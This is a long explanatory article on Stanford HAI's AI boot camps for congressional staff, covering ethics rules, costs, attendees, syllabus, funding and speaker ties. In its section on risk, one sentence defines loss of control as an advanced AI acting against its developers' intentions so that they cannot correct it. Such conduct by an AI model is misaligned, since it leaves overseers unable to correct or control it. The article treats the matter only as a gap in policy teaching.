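# Stanford HAI's AI boot camps for congressional staff: who attended, what they were taught and whether it mattered

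## What is the boot camp, and how does it work?

The Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence is a three-day course at Stanford University, in California, for people who work for the United States Congress. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has run it every August since 2022. Each year HAI flies a few dozen staffers out from Washington and puts them up near the campus. They spend their days in talks by Stanford professors, technology executives and former officials on how AI works and what governments might do about it. The staffers pay only for the ride to the airport in Washington, a charge that stems from congressional ethics rules.

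### The staffers and the institute

A staffer is an employee of a member of Congress, a committee or a party leader's office. Members vote on nearly every subject but can master only a few, so staffers do much of the reading, brief the member and often draft the bill. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the booklet given to attendees of the first AI-only course, similarly describes staff as the people who usually advise members, develop policy proposals and keep a bill moving.

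Their understanding of the technology therefore matters, because somebody has to define which systems an AI law covers. If the definition is too wide, the law covers ordinary spreadsheets, and if it is too narrow, it misses next year's models. Russell Wald, who then ran HAI's policy work and is now its executive director, told VentureBeat in 2023 that AI had spread well beyond the science and technology committees, into areas such as health care and labour. He called the knowledge gap among staffers "fairly significant". Wald is not a neutral judge of the need for a course that HAI runs, but other universities have offered training too. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) lists sessions by Johns Hopkins and Princeton in the same summer.

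HAI is a research institute at Stanford that draws on faculty from law, medicine, economics and other fields as well as computer science. Its stated mission, repeated in Stanford HAI's (2023) write-up of the second course, is to advance "AI research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition." When the course began, HAI was led by John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, the image collection that much of modern AI builds on. James Landay, also a computer scientist, is now the director. The boot camp is one of several courses that HAI offers to officials. According to Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025), more than 3,500 government employees enrolled in 2024 in an online AI series taught with the General Services Administration, a federal agency, and 35 California state policymakers came to campus that December for a single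 day. The congressional course reaches far fewer people than the online series, but each of them spends much more time in it.

### From cybersecurity to AI

Stanford's first boot camp for Congress was a course on cybersecurity, started in August 2014. Its founders were Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies; Herb Lin, a cybersecurity scholar; and Wald, who then handled government affairs for the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre on the Stanford campus. The schedule Hoover published for that first course is similar to those of the later boot camps. It had staffers arriving late on a Monday morning, playing through a simulated crisis, having dinner with former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Google's Eric Schmidt, and visiting a technology company.

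Zegart said the founders started the boot camp because staffers had told them they needed this kind of help. By the third course, in August 2017, it had a waiting list, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*. Zegart and Lin wrote then that they wanted to give staffers a "conceptual framework" for current threats so that they could better anticipate future problems. HAI's AI syllabus has almost the same sentence, but it refers to the "emerging technology landscape" instead of threats.

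The boot camp first included AI in its title in 2019, when Lin and Andrew Grotto of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center led a combined Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp in the last week of August. Hoover, the Cyber Policy Center and HAI co-sponsored it. About half of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's account, *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019), covers cybersecurity. Staffers decided whether a fictional hospital should pay a ransom to hackers, and tried to break into webcams. They also heard Li speak about AI in hospitals and attended a session on machine learning and bias. The AI-only course, which HAI ran alone, followed on 8–10 August 2022.

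This history explains why sources disagree about when the boot camp started. HAI's 2023 write-up gives 2019 as the launch, with 24 attendees. *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024), from LegiStorm, a company that compiles records on congressional staff, including their travel disclosures, gives 2022. HAI is counting the combined edition, since its running total of 76 staffers by 2023 only adds up if it includes the 24 from 2019, along with the 24 that LegiStorm found for 2022 and the 28 that HAI reported for 2023. LegiStorm is counting from the first course on AI alone, which staffers described as "inaugural" in their disclosures.

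2022 is the better start date for the AI course. HAI's 2022 booklet captions a photograph of the 2019 group as a cohort of the *Hoover* boot camp. The date affects who counts as a graduate of the AI course. HAI has noted that one attendee from the first year later joined President Biden's cabinet (VentureBeat presumed this was Katherine Tai, the trade representative), but that person took the 2019 course, which covered ransomware.

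### The rule on privately paid travel

Congress restricts gifts to its staff, and a free trip to California counts as one. The House Ethics Committee treats any travel as a gift if someone other than the traveller or the House pays for it. The present system dates from early 2007, when the House banned privately funded travel with some exceptions. According to Roll Call's *Ethics Offers Travel Rule Guidance* (2007), groups without lobbyists could still pay for trips if the ethics committee approved them first and the travellers disclosed them afterwards. Groups with lobbyists could pay for one night away, or two in special circumstances. Universities were exempt from the ban.

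The exemption still applies, and the boot camp depends on it. The House Ethics Committee's *Travel Regulations* (2021) list American universities as a separate category of permitted sponsor. An organisation that employs a registered lobbyist must declare on its sponsor form that the trip is for a one-day event, with at most two nights' lodging. Universities tick a different box on the same form, and those limits don't apply to them. Stanford can therefore fly House staffers out for three nights of lectures, while an AI company that employs lobbyists cannot.

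A university still has a good deal to declare:

- that no registered lobbyist or foreign agent is financing the trip;
- whether it has accepted money from anyone else to pay for it, and from whom;
- the name of each House invitee, and why it invited that person;
- an hour-by-hour agenda;
- the class of travel, the reason for the location and hotel, and an estimate of the costs.

The person who signs risks criminal prosecution for a knowing falsehood, but the answers can give little detail. The regulations require a staffer's trip to relate to issues that normally fall within that staffer's job. In the papers attached to the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for 2025, Stanford wrote that every invitee had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence", as it had the year before. The committee accepted this, but it doesn't explain to an outsider why HAI picked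 one legislative assistant over another. Stanford also declared itself the trip's sole sponsor in the same papers, which doesn't identify where the institute's money comes from.

### One year's course, from application to disclosure

HAI takes applications in the spring (for 2026 it announced April). According to the programme's web page, *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, HAI wants mid- to senior-level staff with an interest in technology policy. It does not accept congressional fellows, who work on Capitol Hill only temporarily, and does not offer online attendance. HAI then chooses among the applicants for a mix of party, chamber, race and gender. Wald also wanted a spread of offices: "You don't want everyone coming from the Senate Intelligence Committee, right?" Applications rose by 40% in 2023. Everyone who attends has therefore applied and been selected, which matters a good deal in judging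 the camp's effects.

Asking to attend the boot camp is slightly awkward for House staff. Under the guidance on the House Ethics Committee's *Travel* page, they may not solicit trips or go on one they asked to attend. The committee has still approved boot camp trips year after year, presumably because HAI issues the open call and a formal invitation follows.

The ethics paperwork then has to be done quickly. The fullest public record of one staffer's trip is the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024), with its attachments, for a House member's legislative director. HAI wrote to welcome this staffer on Friday 5 July 2024 and wanted the ethics forms submitted by Monday 8 July, because the ethics committee asks for them 30 days before departure. The committee's approval letter came on 29 July, a week before the flight. In 2023, one committee aide got approval on 2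 August for a trip on 7 August.

On Monday 5 August the group left Dulles airport at 7:01 a.m., landed in San Francisco before ten, and was due in a Stanford classroom at eleven. Sessions ran into the evening on all three days, and the return flight left on Thursday morning. The staffers had to get to Dulles on their own because of the "72-hour clock" described in HAI's information sheet. Under the House regulations a trip begins on the day the sponsor starts paying, and HAI had planned 72 full hours, so the clock would have started too early if HAI had paid for a taxi in Washington.

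HAI did not record the daytime discussions or invite the press to them. All sessions except the industry panel and the keynote dinner ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear but not say who said it. These restrictions probably make conversation franker, but they also limit the public record of most sessions to a title, a list of speakers and a paragraph of description that HAI wrote beforehand.

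After the trip, Stanford has ten days to give each House traveller a statement of what it spent. The traveller files this with the Clerk of the House within 15 days of returning, along with the approval letter and the earlier forms. The member who employs the staffer must also sign to confirm that the costs were necessary and that the trip would not look like using public office for private gain. Senate staffers file disclosures with their own chamber.

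### What it costs per head

The travel cost can be calculated from those statements. The 2023 figures come from a form that covers a group of House travellers (Clerk of the House, 2023). The 2024 figures are for the legislative director already mentioned, and the 2025 figures are for one committee aide (Clerk of the House, *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*, 2025).

| | Airfare | Ground transport | Hotel (3 nights) | Meals | Total |
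|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $666.20 | $190.41 | $735.00 | $259.00 | $1,850.61 |
| 2024 | $515.99 | $117.90 | $735.00 | $249.00 | $1,617.89 |
| 2025 | $719.03 | $85.40 | $576.00 | $322.00 | $1,702.43 |

The first year was more expensive. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists 24 trips totaling $51,349, or about $2,140 each.

The meal figures are probably not what the food actually cost. The sponsor certifies on the form that it is reporting actual costs "and not a per diem", yet in all three years the figures exactly match the government's daily allowance. This makes little difference to the total. The forms leave out a much larger cost, the time of the professors who teach, the HAI employees who spend months organising, and the people who write and run the crisis simulation, because it doesn't count as a travel expense. The totals cover only getting staffers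 to Stanford, housing them and feeding them. The full cost of the course is higher, but HAI does not have to disclose by how much.

### What the organisers want, and what they have learned about format

HAI usually describes the goal as giving staffers the knowledge "to think critically about regulating and governing this emerging technology." Wald told VentureBeat that the aim was to give people tools for analysis and not to "tell them what to do". Wald also said that, during the earlier cybersecurity boot camps, someone on the Intelligence Committee had told a colleague that Stanford would do the nation a service if it could raise staff's general knowledge from a three to a five out of ten.

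The institute's directors have been more ambitious and less neutral. In 2022 Li and Etchemendy hoped that attendees would take the lessons back to Washington "to shape and guide legislation". Li, Landay and Wald went further in their signed welcome note in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), telling staffers that "lasting leadership in AI requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". That may well be true, but it is also a request for public money from people who work in that ecosystem, and it fits poorly with not telling anyone what to do.

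Wald firmly believes the course should not take place in Washington. "I won't do it in D.C. because life is going to intervene," Wald told VentureBeat, giving the example of a child with a cold. Someone who has boarded a plane to California has made a different sort of commitment. On the ethics forms, Stanford gives another reason, that holding the course on its own campus lets California-based faculty take part. The drawback is that fewer staffers can attend. Johns Hopkins met about 50 in Washington on a single Friday in July 2024, with no airfares to pay, roughly twice as many as Stanford flew out the following month. Wald's reasoning seems sensible, but it is an organiser's judgement and not the result of a comparison.

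Wald also decided against having staffers build anything. The course opens with a tutorial on what AI is, but Wald considers programmes that ask people to open their laptops and train a model "actually counterproductive", because staffers need to know what the technology can and cannot do and how it affects society. In 2019 staffers used computers in the hacking exercise, but the hands-on part now consists of demonstrations in Stanford's laboratories.

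HAI brings together speakers from different disciplines and staffers from both parties, partly so that staffers get to know counterparts from the other party whom they might later need. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer who has long taught the session on AI safety, said that "the value flows in both directions," with faculty gaining a better understanding of the government's concerns and some taking the staffers' questions back into their research.

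## Who has attended, and what were they taught about AI and its risks?

About 130 congressional staffers attended the AI boot camp in its first five years. The total is approximate because the published counts measure different things. LegiStorm counts the names on participant lists in House and Senate travel disclosures. Stanford HAI announced its own number in 2023, and Stanford University's undated notice *AI boot camp for policymakers* gives a figure of 25 for an unnamed year. For 2026, the best record is Stanford HAI's booklet, which has a biography of each staffer it expected to attend.

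| Year | Dates | Staffers | Democratic / Republican | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8–10 August | 24 | 13 / 11 | LegiStorm |
| 2023 | 7–9 August | 28 or 32 | 15 / 16 (of the 32) | Stanford HAI (28); LegiStorm (32) |
| 2024 | 5–7 August | 27 | 13 / 13 | LegiStorm |
| 2025 | 11–13 August | probably 25 | no figure | Stanford University |
| 2026 | 10–12 August | 24 expected | 11 / 10, plus 3 committee aides with no party given | Stanford HAI |

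LegiStorm's count for 2023 is four higher than HAI's 28, but HAI's is probably more accurate. HAI published it eight days after the course ended, and it fits HAI's running total of 76 since 2019, which would be 80 with LegiStorm's count. Participant lists also tend to run high, because people drop out. The papers filed with the Clerk of the House in 2024 include a list of 18 House staff from early July and a list of 16 from a week after the course. If LegiStorm used an early list for 2023, dropouts could explain the four extra names. Its party figures for 2023 and 2024 also add up to one less than its total for each year, perhaps because one person each year worked for an office without a party.

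The figure of 25 most likely belongs to 2025, since it matches no count for the three earlier years. It could also be the final number for 2026, if someone joined after HAI printed the booklet. Stanford University (2025) attached a list of invitees to its 2025 travel papers, but the list covers only the House, so it would not give a total for both chambers. The 2026 figure is also provisional, because the booklet may not match attendance. The 2022 booklet from Stanford HAI has 26 biographies, but LegiStorm found only 24 trips.

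The numbers of Republican and Democratic attendees have never differed by more than two. HAI selects for a mix of parties, so the even split mostly reflects its selection. LegiStorm treats the split as a sign that the parties are about equally interested in the course, which doesn't follow. The number of applicants from each party would be better evidence of interest.

### Which offices sent people

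Twelve of the 26 staffers in the 2022 booklet worked for congressional committees, including the House committees on intelligence, the judiciary, foreign affairs, science and financial services. Senior staffers included the head of the Republican staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the executive director of the Congressional Black Caucus.

The House aides who took the course in 2024 included a senior policy adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson and the national security adviser to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Dan Crenshaw's chief of staff, a health adviser to Anna Eshoo, and an aide to the appropriations subcommittee for transport and housing also attended. Ayanna Pressley, a progressive Democrat, and Clay Higgins, a conservative Republican, each sent someone.

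By 2026, only three of the 24 staffers expected to attend worked for committees. Two came from the House and Senate appropriations committees, which decide how much federal agencies can spend, and the third from the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Two more worked for Republican policy groups, one in each chamber. Almost everyone else advised a single member, including Senators Ted Cruz, Mike Rounds, Josh Hawley and Maria Cantwell and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. The drop in committee staff may matter, because committees usually revise bills before the full chamber considers them. It could equally be due to chance in who applied that spring.

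A second change is that more attendees already worked on AI, which makes it harder to judge what the course achieves. In 2022 only two of the 26 biographies mentioned AI at all. One belonged to Obernolte's legislative director, who had studied philosophy and, by the same account, nothing related to computer science. In 2026, 11 of 24 biographies described AI as part of the staffer's work. Obernolte's office this time sent an aide who had helped draft the final report of the House's bipartisan AI task force and was already working on bills for a national AI framework. Rounds's aide had worked at a firm that helps companies adopt AI. These people would have known a good deal about AI policy without the course.

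HAI has also admitted staff who are not AI specialists. The 2026 group included Senator Adam Schiff's energy adviser, a health aide to Representative Michael Rulli, and a national security adviser to Cruz who had come from the Defense Intelligence Agency. They probably have more to learn from a general course than the task force's drafter does.

### What stayed in the syllabus and what changed

The agendas for 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 all include sessions on data, safety, health care, education, jobs and the government's own use of AI, as well as a panel of people from industry. HAI added a session on governance in 2023 and has kept it. It reuses its descriptions of these sessions with light editing. For example, in the syllabus for the second cohort, HAI described the US shortage of health workers as "incredible" (Stanford HAI, 2023), and by 2026 it had changed the word to "notable".

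The course now includes less technical teaching. From 2022 to 2024 it opened with an hour-long session by Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on neural networks and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model little by little to reduce its errors. Later that day, Percy Liang explained how companies build foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. Neither session is on the 2026 agenda. The Stanford HAI syllabus for 2025 opened with a half-hour talk on "human-centered AI", AI designed around the needs of its users and society, which grew to an hour in 2026. The closest thing to a technical introduction in 2026 was a session on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a person, which was due to cover how they work. HAI may have decided that staffers no longer needed the basics. That was probably right for the 11 who worked on AI, but a health aide in 2026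 would have had less of an introduction than one in 2023.

Hardware and industry took up much of the programme. In 2024 HAI added a session on chips and a visit to Stanford's robotics centre. In 2026 it added an hour on robotics to that visit and introduced sessions on scientific discovery, updating old laws, and agents. The climate session of earlier years covered both what AI could do about global warming and how AI's own electricity use affects the climate. Its successor, "Powering AI", covers only the electricity use, mainly how to meet or reduce demand.

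The keynote dinner changed the most. In 2022, 2023 and 2024 it was about democracy, and the main worries were disinformation and surveillance by authoritarian governments. The 2026 dinner, "The New American Industrial Era", was about how to build an "AI stack", the whole chain from chips to software, in the United States. HAI gives no reason for the change, but it fits the hosts' welcome note that year, which mentions bipartisan discussions in Washington about strengthening American leadership in AI. The course needs applicants from both parties, so it has an incentive to cover what Congress is already discussing.

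The 2025 course was probably similar to the 2026 one, because HAI seems to have adapted the 2026 booklet from the previous year's and missed a date. The booklet's description pages are headed "Monday, August 11", which is when the 2025 course began. The 2026 course began on Monday, August 10.

### The Taiwan Strait exercise

For two years the largest item on the programme was a three-hour crisis simulation, while most sessions lasted one hour. Staffers played the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, and responded to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait that involved the possible deployment of AI. The briefing and first phase took 90 minutes. After a working lunch, staffers spent another 90 minutes on the second phase and on reporting their decisions.

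Three people ran the session in 2023, including Brad Boyd, who had directed work on AI for combat at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. An hour on China followed. In 2024, a manager from the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme helped run the session, and the next one was on AI and intelligence agencies.

The exercise grew out of the simulated crises in Stanford's cybersecurity boot camps, and it was the only part of the AI course in which staffers had to make decisions and deal with the simulated consequences. It is hard to say what it taught about AI, because the syllabus does not specify what the AI in the scenario did, whose it was, or whether it worked. An exercise about whether to trust a faulty targeting system would teach something quite different from one in which AI was just another weapon.

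It is uncertain whether the 2025 cohort played the simulation. Stanford HAI (2025) advertised a three-hour simulation on its event page, but it had used the same paragraph word for word since 2023, so the page is weak evidence that the simulation took place. The simulation is not on the 2026 agenda. That year's course consisted of talks, panels, including a 90-minute one on national security, and two laboratory visits.

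### What the course has meant by "risk"

The word "risk" covers several dangers that have little in common. A system can fail at its job, as when a driverless car misreads a road sign. Misuse occurs when a system works properly but helps someone who means harm, such as a person planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Developers test their models for the "dangerous capabilities" that would make this possible. Loss of control occurs when an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it. These dangers need different remedies, since better testing on unusual roads helps prevent a driverless car's mistakes but does not prevent misuse.

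The course has one session with risk in its title, "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI". In all four agendas, it lasts an hour and is on the first day. Its description is about failure, and mentions driverless vehicles, autonomous aircraft, biased inputs, changing conditions, and explainability (working out why a system did what it did). It also lists a discussion of how developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. HAI had written the description by August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and four years later had changed only the grammar.

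The emphasis on aircraft makes sense given its teachers' backgrounds. Mykel Kochenderfer's early work led to a collision-avoidance programme for planes, and the co-teacher in 2022, who ran Stanford's Center for AI Safety, also did research on aviation. Teaching risk this way can be useful because people in aviation have long had to decide how rare a disaster must be before the public will accept it, and legislators will need to make similar judgements about AI. But the approach assumes that everyone agrees on what the system is supposed to do, as they do about keeping planes from colliding. That assumption doesn't hold for misuse, where the problem is the user's aim, or for loss of control, where it is the system's own aim.

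Other sessions covered other dangers. The table gives the scheduled hours for sessions whose descriptions focus on a particular harm or threat. It leaves out 2025 and sessions on topics such as health care and education, which mix benefits and risks too closely to separate.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable systems and accidents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biased data and privacy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
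| Deepfakes, disinformation and surveillance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| War, espionage and rivalry with China | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Effects on jobs | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Climate and energy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addiction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI agents (jobs, security, delegated control) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

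Some of these hours include dinner, notably the two and a half on jobs in 2026. The classification is also rough, since a war game about AI could easily include misuse, but the pattern is fairly clear. In its first two years the course gave as much scheduled time to addiction as to safety, and it has never advertised a session on loss of control. It covered misuse until 2024, with sessions on deepfakes and state surveillance. By 2026 those sessions were gone, and none on more dangerous kinds of misuse had replaced them.

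Three of the 2026 session descriptions come closest to the missing subjects. The governance description mentions institutes that help governments evaluate AI, and laws that put "guardrails around model development". Such rules often concern dangerous capabilities, but the description doesn't say which dangers the guardrails are for. The description of the session on agents lists "delegation of control" as a concern, after lost jobs and security flaws. People delegate control when they let software book their travel, for instance, but they lose control only if they can't take the decision back, which the description doesn't mention. The scientific discovery description mentions AI that predicts protein structures, but not the worry that similar tools could help someone design a toxin.

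The session descriptions are a poor guide to what speakers said. The description of the closing talk on the "cutting edge" of AI still gave image generators as its first example in 2026, as it had in 2022, but the speakers probably went further. Several people on the 2026 programme were well placed to go beyond the descriptions of their sessions. Rob Reich, on the governance panel, had recently been a senior adviser at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up to test advanced models. Andy Zhang, who moderated the agents session, had led the development of Cybench, a test of how well AI agents can hack. Riana Pfefferkorn, who taught the deepfakes session in earlier years, was on the 2026 law panel and may have raised deepfakes there.

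Misuse and loss of control received little time. Even if the speakers had spent all of the safety, governance and agents sessions on them, the total would have been three hours out of nearly 24, counting the evening events. The true figure must be a good deal lower, because those sessions also had to cover aircraft, foreign regulation and jobs. Outsiders can check two of the 2025 sessions, the industry panel and a discussion titled "Open Innovation in an Era of Global AI Competition", because Stanford HAI has put them online.

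Some staffers arrived already interested in the subject. The biography of Hawley's policy counsel in the 2026 booklet lists a special interest in "AI alignment and control", the research field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to keep them correctable. No session description in the booklet mentions this field.

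## Who pays, who speaks, and whose views do staffers hear?

A charitable foundation reportedly paid for most of the 2023 boot camp, and nearly all the people on the agendas come from Stanford. Companies supply only a handful of speakers each year, but those speakers tend to get good slots. In 2026, HAI booked the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, for the main dinner.

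### Who paid

The ethics forms list Stanford as the sponsor, but in August 2023 Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity named after the founder of a technology publishing company, paid for most of that year's course. Two summaries of Tiku's article, *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers* and one by Best of AI, agree on this. The second also reports Wald's assurance that HAI's policy division takes no corporate money. The sum was probably modest. If flights, hotel and food for all 28 staffers cost as much per person as they did for the House travellers, the total was about $52,000.

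The public paperwork doesn't mention the foundation. On the sponsor form that Wald completed in June 2023, Stanford had to declare whether it had accepted "funds intended directly or indirectly to finance any aspect of the trip." The form data filed with the Clerk of the House show that Stanford answered that it had not, and the space for additional sponsors is blank. This may be consistent with Tiku's report, because the foundation could have given HAI a general grant for policy work, which Stanford might not have counted as money for a particular trip. But anyone who read only the form would conclude that Stanford had paid for everything itself.

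The evidence of McGovern money also covers only one year. Stanford again called itself the sole sponsor in 2025, and in their 2026 welcome letter the hosts thanked the speakers and HAI's staff but no donor.

Wald's assurance covered only the policy division, and HAI as a whole had support from Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the chatbot company Inflection AI. Wald has since moved from running the policy division to running the institute. According to HAI's 2026 booklet, Vanessa Parli now manages both HAI's research partnerships with industry and its policy engagement. None of this shows that a company has paid for the boot camp, but a promise about the policy division's budget would be less reassuring today than it was in 2023.

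### Who is on the agenda

Most sessions have had only Stanford speakers, although Stanford HAI promises on its web page that each session will feature Stanford scholars, leaders from Silicon Valley and "pioneers from civil society organizations." The table counts everyone named on the final agendas for 2023 and 2024 and in the 2026 booklet, including moderators, HAI's own staff and the people who ran the crisis simulation. The 2024 agenda comes from the papers attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Primary Trip Sponsor Form*.

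| Main affiliation | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (and one MIT visitor) | 40 (91%) | 37 (84%) | 46 (90%) |
| Companies and investors | 4 (9%) | 6 (14%) | 4 (8%) |
| Civil society and think tanks | 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| Serving government officials | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 44 | 51 |

Many of the Stanford speakers used to work in government, including Condoleezza Rice and, in 2026, a former under secretary of defense.

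Counting by main job hides a good many company ties. An earlier 2023 agenda, attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2023), listed Peter Norvig, who taught the opening session, as a director of research at Google as well as a Stanford fellow. The final version gave only the Stanford post. In the 2026 booklet, at least six of the 46 Stanford speakers have current roles at technology or defence companies:

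- John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.
- Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, an AI company.
- Rice sits on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software.
- Philip Wong, who co-taught the session on chips, advises the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as its chief scientist.
- Sanmi Koyejo, who co-taught the session on safety, spends time at Google.
- Amy Zegart sits on the board of Kratos, a defence contractor.

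Including these six, about one in five speakers had a current company role. Staffers could have learned of all these ties from the biographies in the booklet.

HAI also tends to invite executives it already knows. Of the four company speakers in 2023, James Manyika of Google and the investor Heidi Roizen sat on HAI's advisory council, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-chaired the steering committee of HAI's AI Index, an annual report on the field. The agenda listed no HAI role for the fourth, Chloé Bakalar, Meta's chief ethicist. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) also lists Bakalar, Clark and Rice as speakers.

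### From the panel to the main dinner

Company speakers have mostly appeared on one panel, on "the role of business", and that panel has become less academic. In 2023 it included a Stanford computer scientist, and the moderator was Rob Reich, a political theorist who co-wrote a book on where big technology companies went wrong. In 2024 the panelists came from Salesforce, Scale AI, Credo AI and the investment firm Conviction, and another investor moderated. The 2026 panel had Conviction's founder again, a senior director from Google DeepMind, and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Parli, who handles HAI's industry partnerships, moderated.

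The speakers at the keynote dinner changed more. In 2023 and 2024 they were Stanford academics, HAI staff and the president of a think tank. A photograph in the 2026 booklet shows Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, with Wald, Li and Rice at the 2025 course, apparently on that year's dinner panel. For 2026 HAI scheduled Jensen Huang of Nvidia to appear with the same three people. HAI prepared the booklet before the course, so it doesn't show whether he spoke.

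Sessions with a speaker from a company or investment firm took up an hour and three-quarters in both 2023 and 2024. These were an hour-long panel and a 45-minute talk on the "cutting edge" of AI, which Manyika gave with Li. In 2026 there were fewer such speakers than in 2024, but the panel and keynote dinner took up two and a half hours out of nearly 24. That figure leaves out the "cutting edge" talk, which Hennessy was due to give with a law professor, because the table lists Hennessy under Stanford. In all three years, the programme therefore listed someone with a senior position at Google or its parent for that talk.

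Press coverage probably overstates the companies' dominance, because journalists could attend only the industry panel and the keynote dinner, and the professors did most of their teaching in the other sessions.

### What the companies wanted from Congress

The companies wanted different policies. Two weeks before the 2023 course, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked a Senate subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime for powerful models. Google preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields and argued against a single new regulator. Meta had just released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download and wanted to remain free to release models this way. In March 2025, five months before Friar's visit, OpenAI had asked the White House for a federal approach that would override state AI laws.

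Nvidia's interest in 2026 was more immediate, because the government decides which chips the company may sell to China. After meeting Republican senators in December 2025, Huang argued against selling China weakened chips, saying "They won't accept that," according to Fortune (2025). He was in Washington again on 28 July 2026, two weeks before the dinner. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) describes a visit meant to calm lawmakers and officials, including a meeting with the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. That December, senators questioned Huang about the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, as PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports.

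The dinner's theme, an American-built "AI stack", suited Nvidia, whose chips are the most valuable part of that stack. The expected guests included a lawyer for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. That doesn't make the dinner improper, since the committee's staff have good reason to question Huang. But the only other speakers were Li, who runs an AI company, and Rice, who sits on the board of one, with Wald as moderator. Staffers would have learned more if an advocate of tighter export controls had also spoken.

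### What Stanford wants from Congress

Stanford has its own interests to advance in Congress. In their 2026 letter, the hosts call for sustained investment in academic research, arguing that decades of publicly funded work "seeded" today's leading AI systems. The historical case for this is good, and the hosts have been making it for years. Li pressed President Biden in 2023 to invest heavily in American research, and had earlier served on the federal task force that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for academics. Wald co-wrote a 2021 publication on building it.

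The 2026 programme also included a look at what such money buys. Staffers were due to spend an hour at SLAC, a national laboratory that Stanford operates for the Department of Energy, and then attend a session on AI in scientific discovery. The group included staff from both appropriations committees, which fund that department. Wong, who advises TSMC, also leads a research hub funded by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

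The 2023 sponsor form asked Stanford to describe its interest in the subject of the trip. Stanford replied that it sought "to promote the public welfare" and would teach staffers critical thinking about technology policy. It didn't mention research funding. A university's interest in grants is less troubling than a chipmaker's interest in looser export rules, but it may be harder to notice. Staffers expect Nvidia's chief executive to argue for Nvidia, but they may be slower to discount a professor's case for research funding.

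HAI's outlook may also help explain why the agendas have so little on misuse and loss of control. In the meeting with Biden, Li talked about AI's benefits and American research and did not dwell on predictions that AI could endanger humanity. Pressure from companies is a weaker explanation, at least for 2023. Amodei had just warned the Senate that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, so Anthropic was emphasizing these risks more than the course did.

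### Who is missing

Tiku's article included a comment from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser. According to *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*, he argued that understanding the technology's dangers requires engaging with the people who live with them. Civil society groups, according to the same summary, have far fewer resources than the companies and billionaires trying to shape policy. The comment seems to have been about AI policy in general rather than Stanford's speaker list in particular.

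However, it fits the list quite well. The session on jobs has featured the economist Erik Brynjolfsson every time, alone in 2024 and 2026 and with a former White House adviser in 2023, but never a trade unionist. The health sessions had doctors, data scientists and experts in health policy and law, but nobody from a patients' group. No agenda included anyone from a nonprofit that works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. The nearest to an exception was Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who studies how to hold AI systems accountable. She was on the 2026 governance panel and was about to join HAI.

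One fair reply is that the faculty criticise companies, sometimes to their faces. The 2023 cohort heard from a psychiatrist about technology and addiction and from a privacy researcher about data collection. A House Republican's legislative director then told the panelists from Meta and Anthropic that the course had shown how well AI could spread misinformation, and asked what AI companies were obliged to do before the 2024 election. Clark suggested that the FBI or intelligence agencies could brief companies on what election manipulation to look for. That answer left part of the job to the government, but the staffer had used the professors' teaching to question an executive, as one would hope.

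HAI's other defence, that it informs staffers without telling them how to legislate, is less convincing, because a course can influence people through its choice of speakers without recommending any bills. That matters most for staffers who arrive knowing little, and the newsletter *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023) quotes Tiku's description of the 2023 group as "information-starved staffers". The criticism is stronger when it is about who is absent than about how many executives are present, because even without the industry panel, staffers would hear about automation only from people whose jobs are fairly safe.

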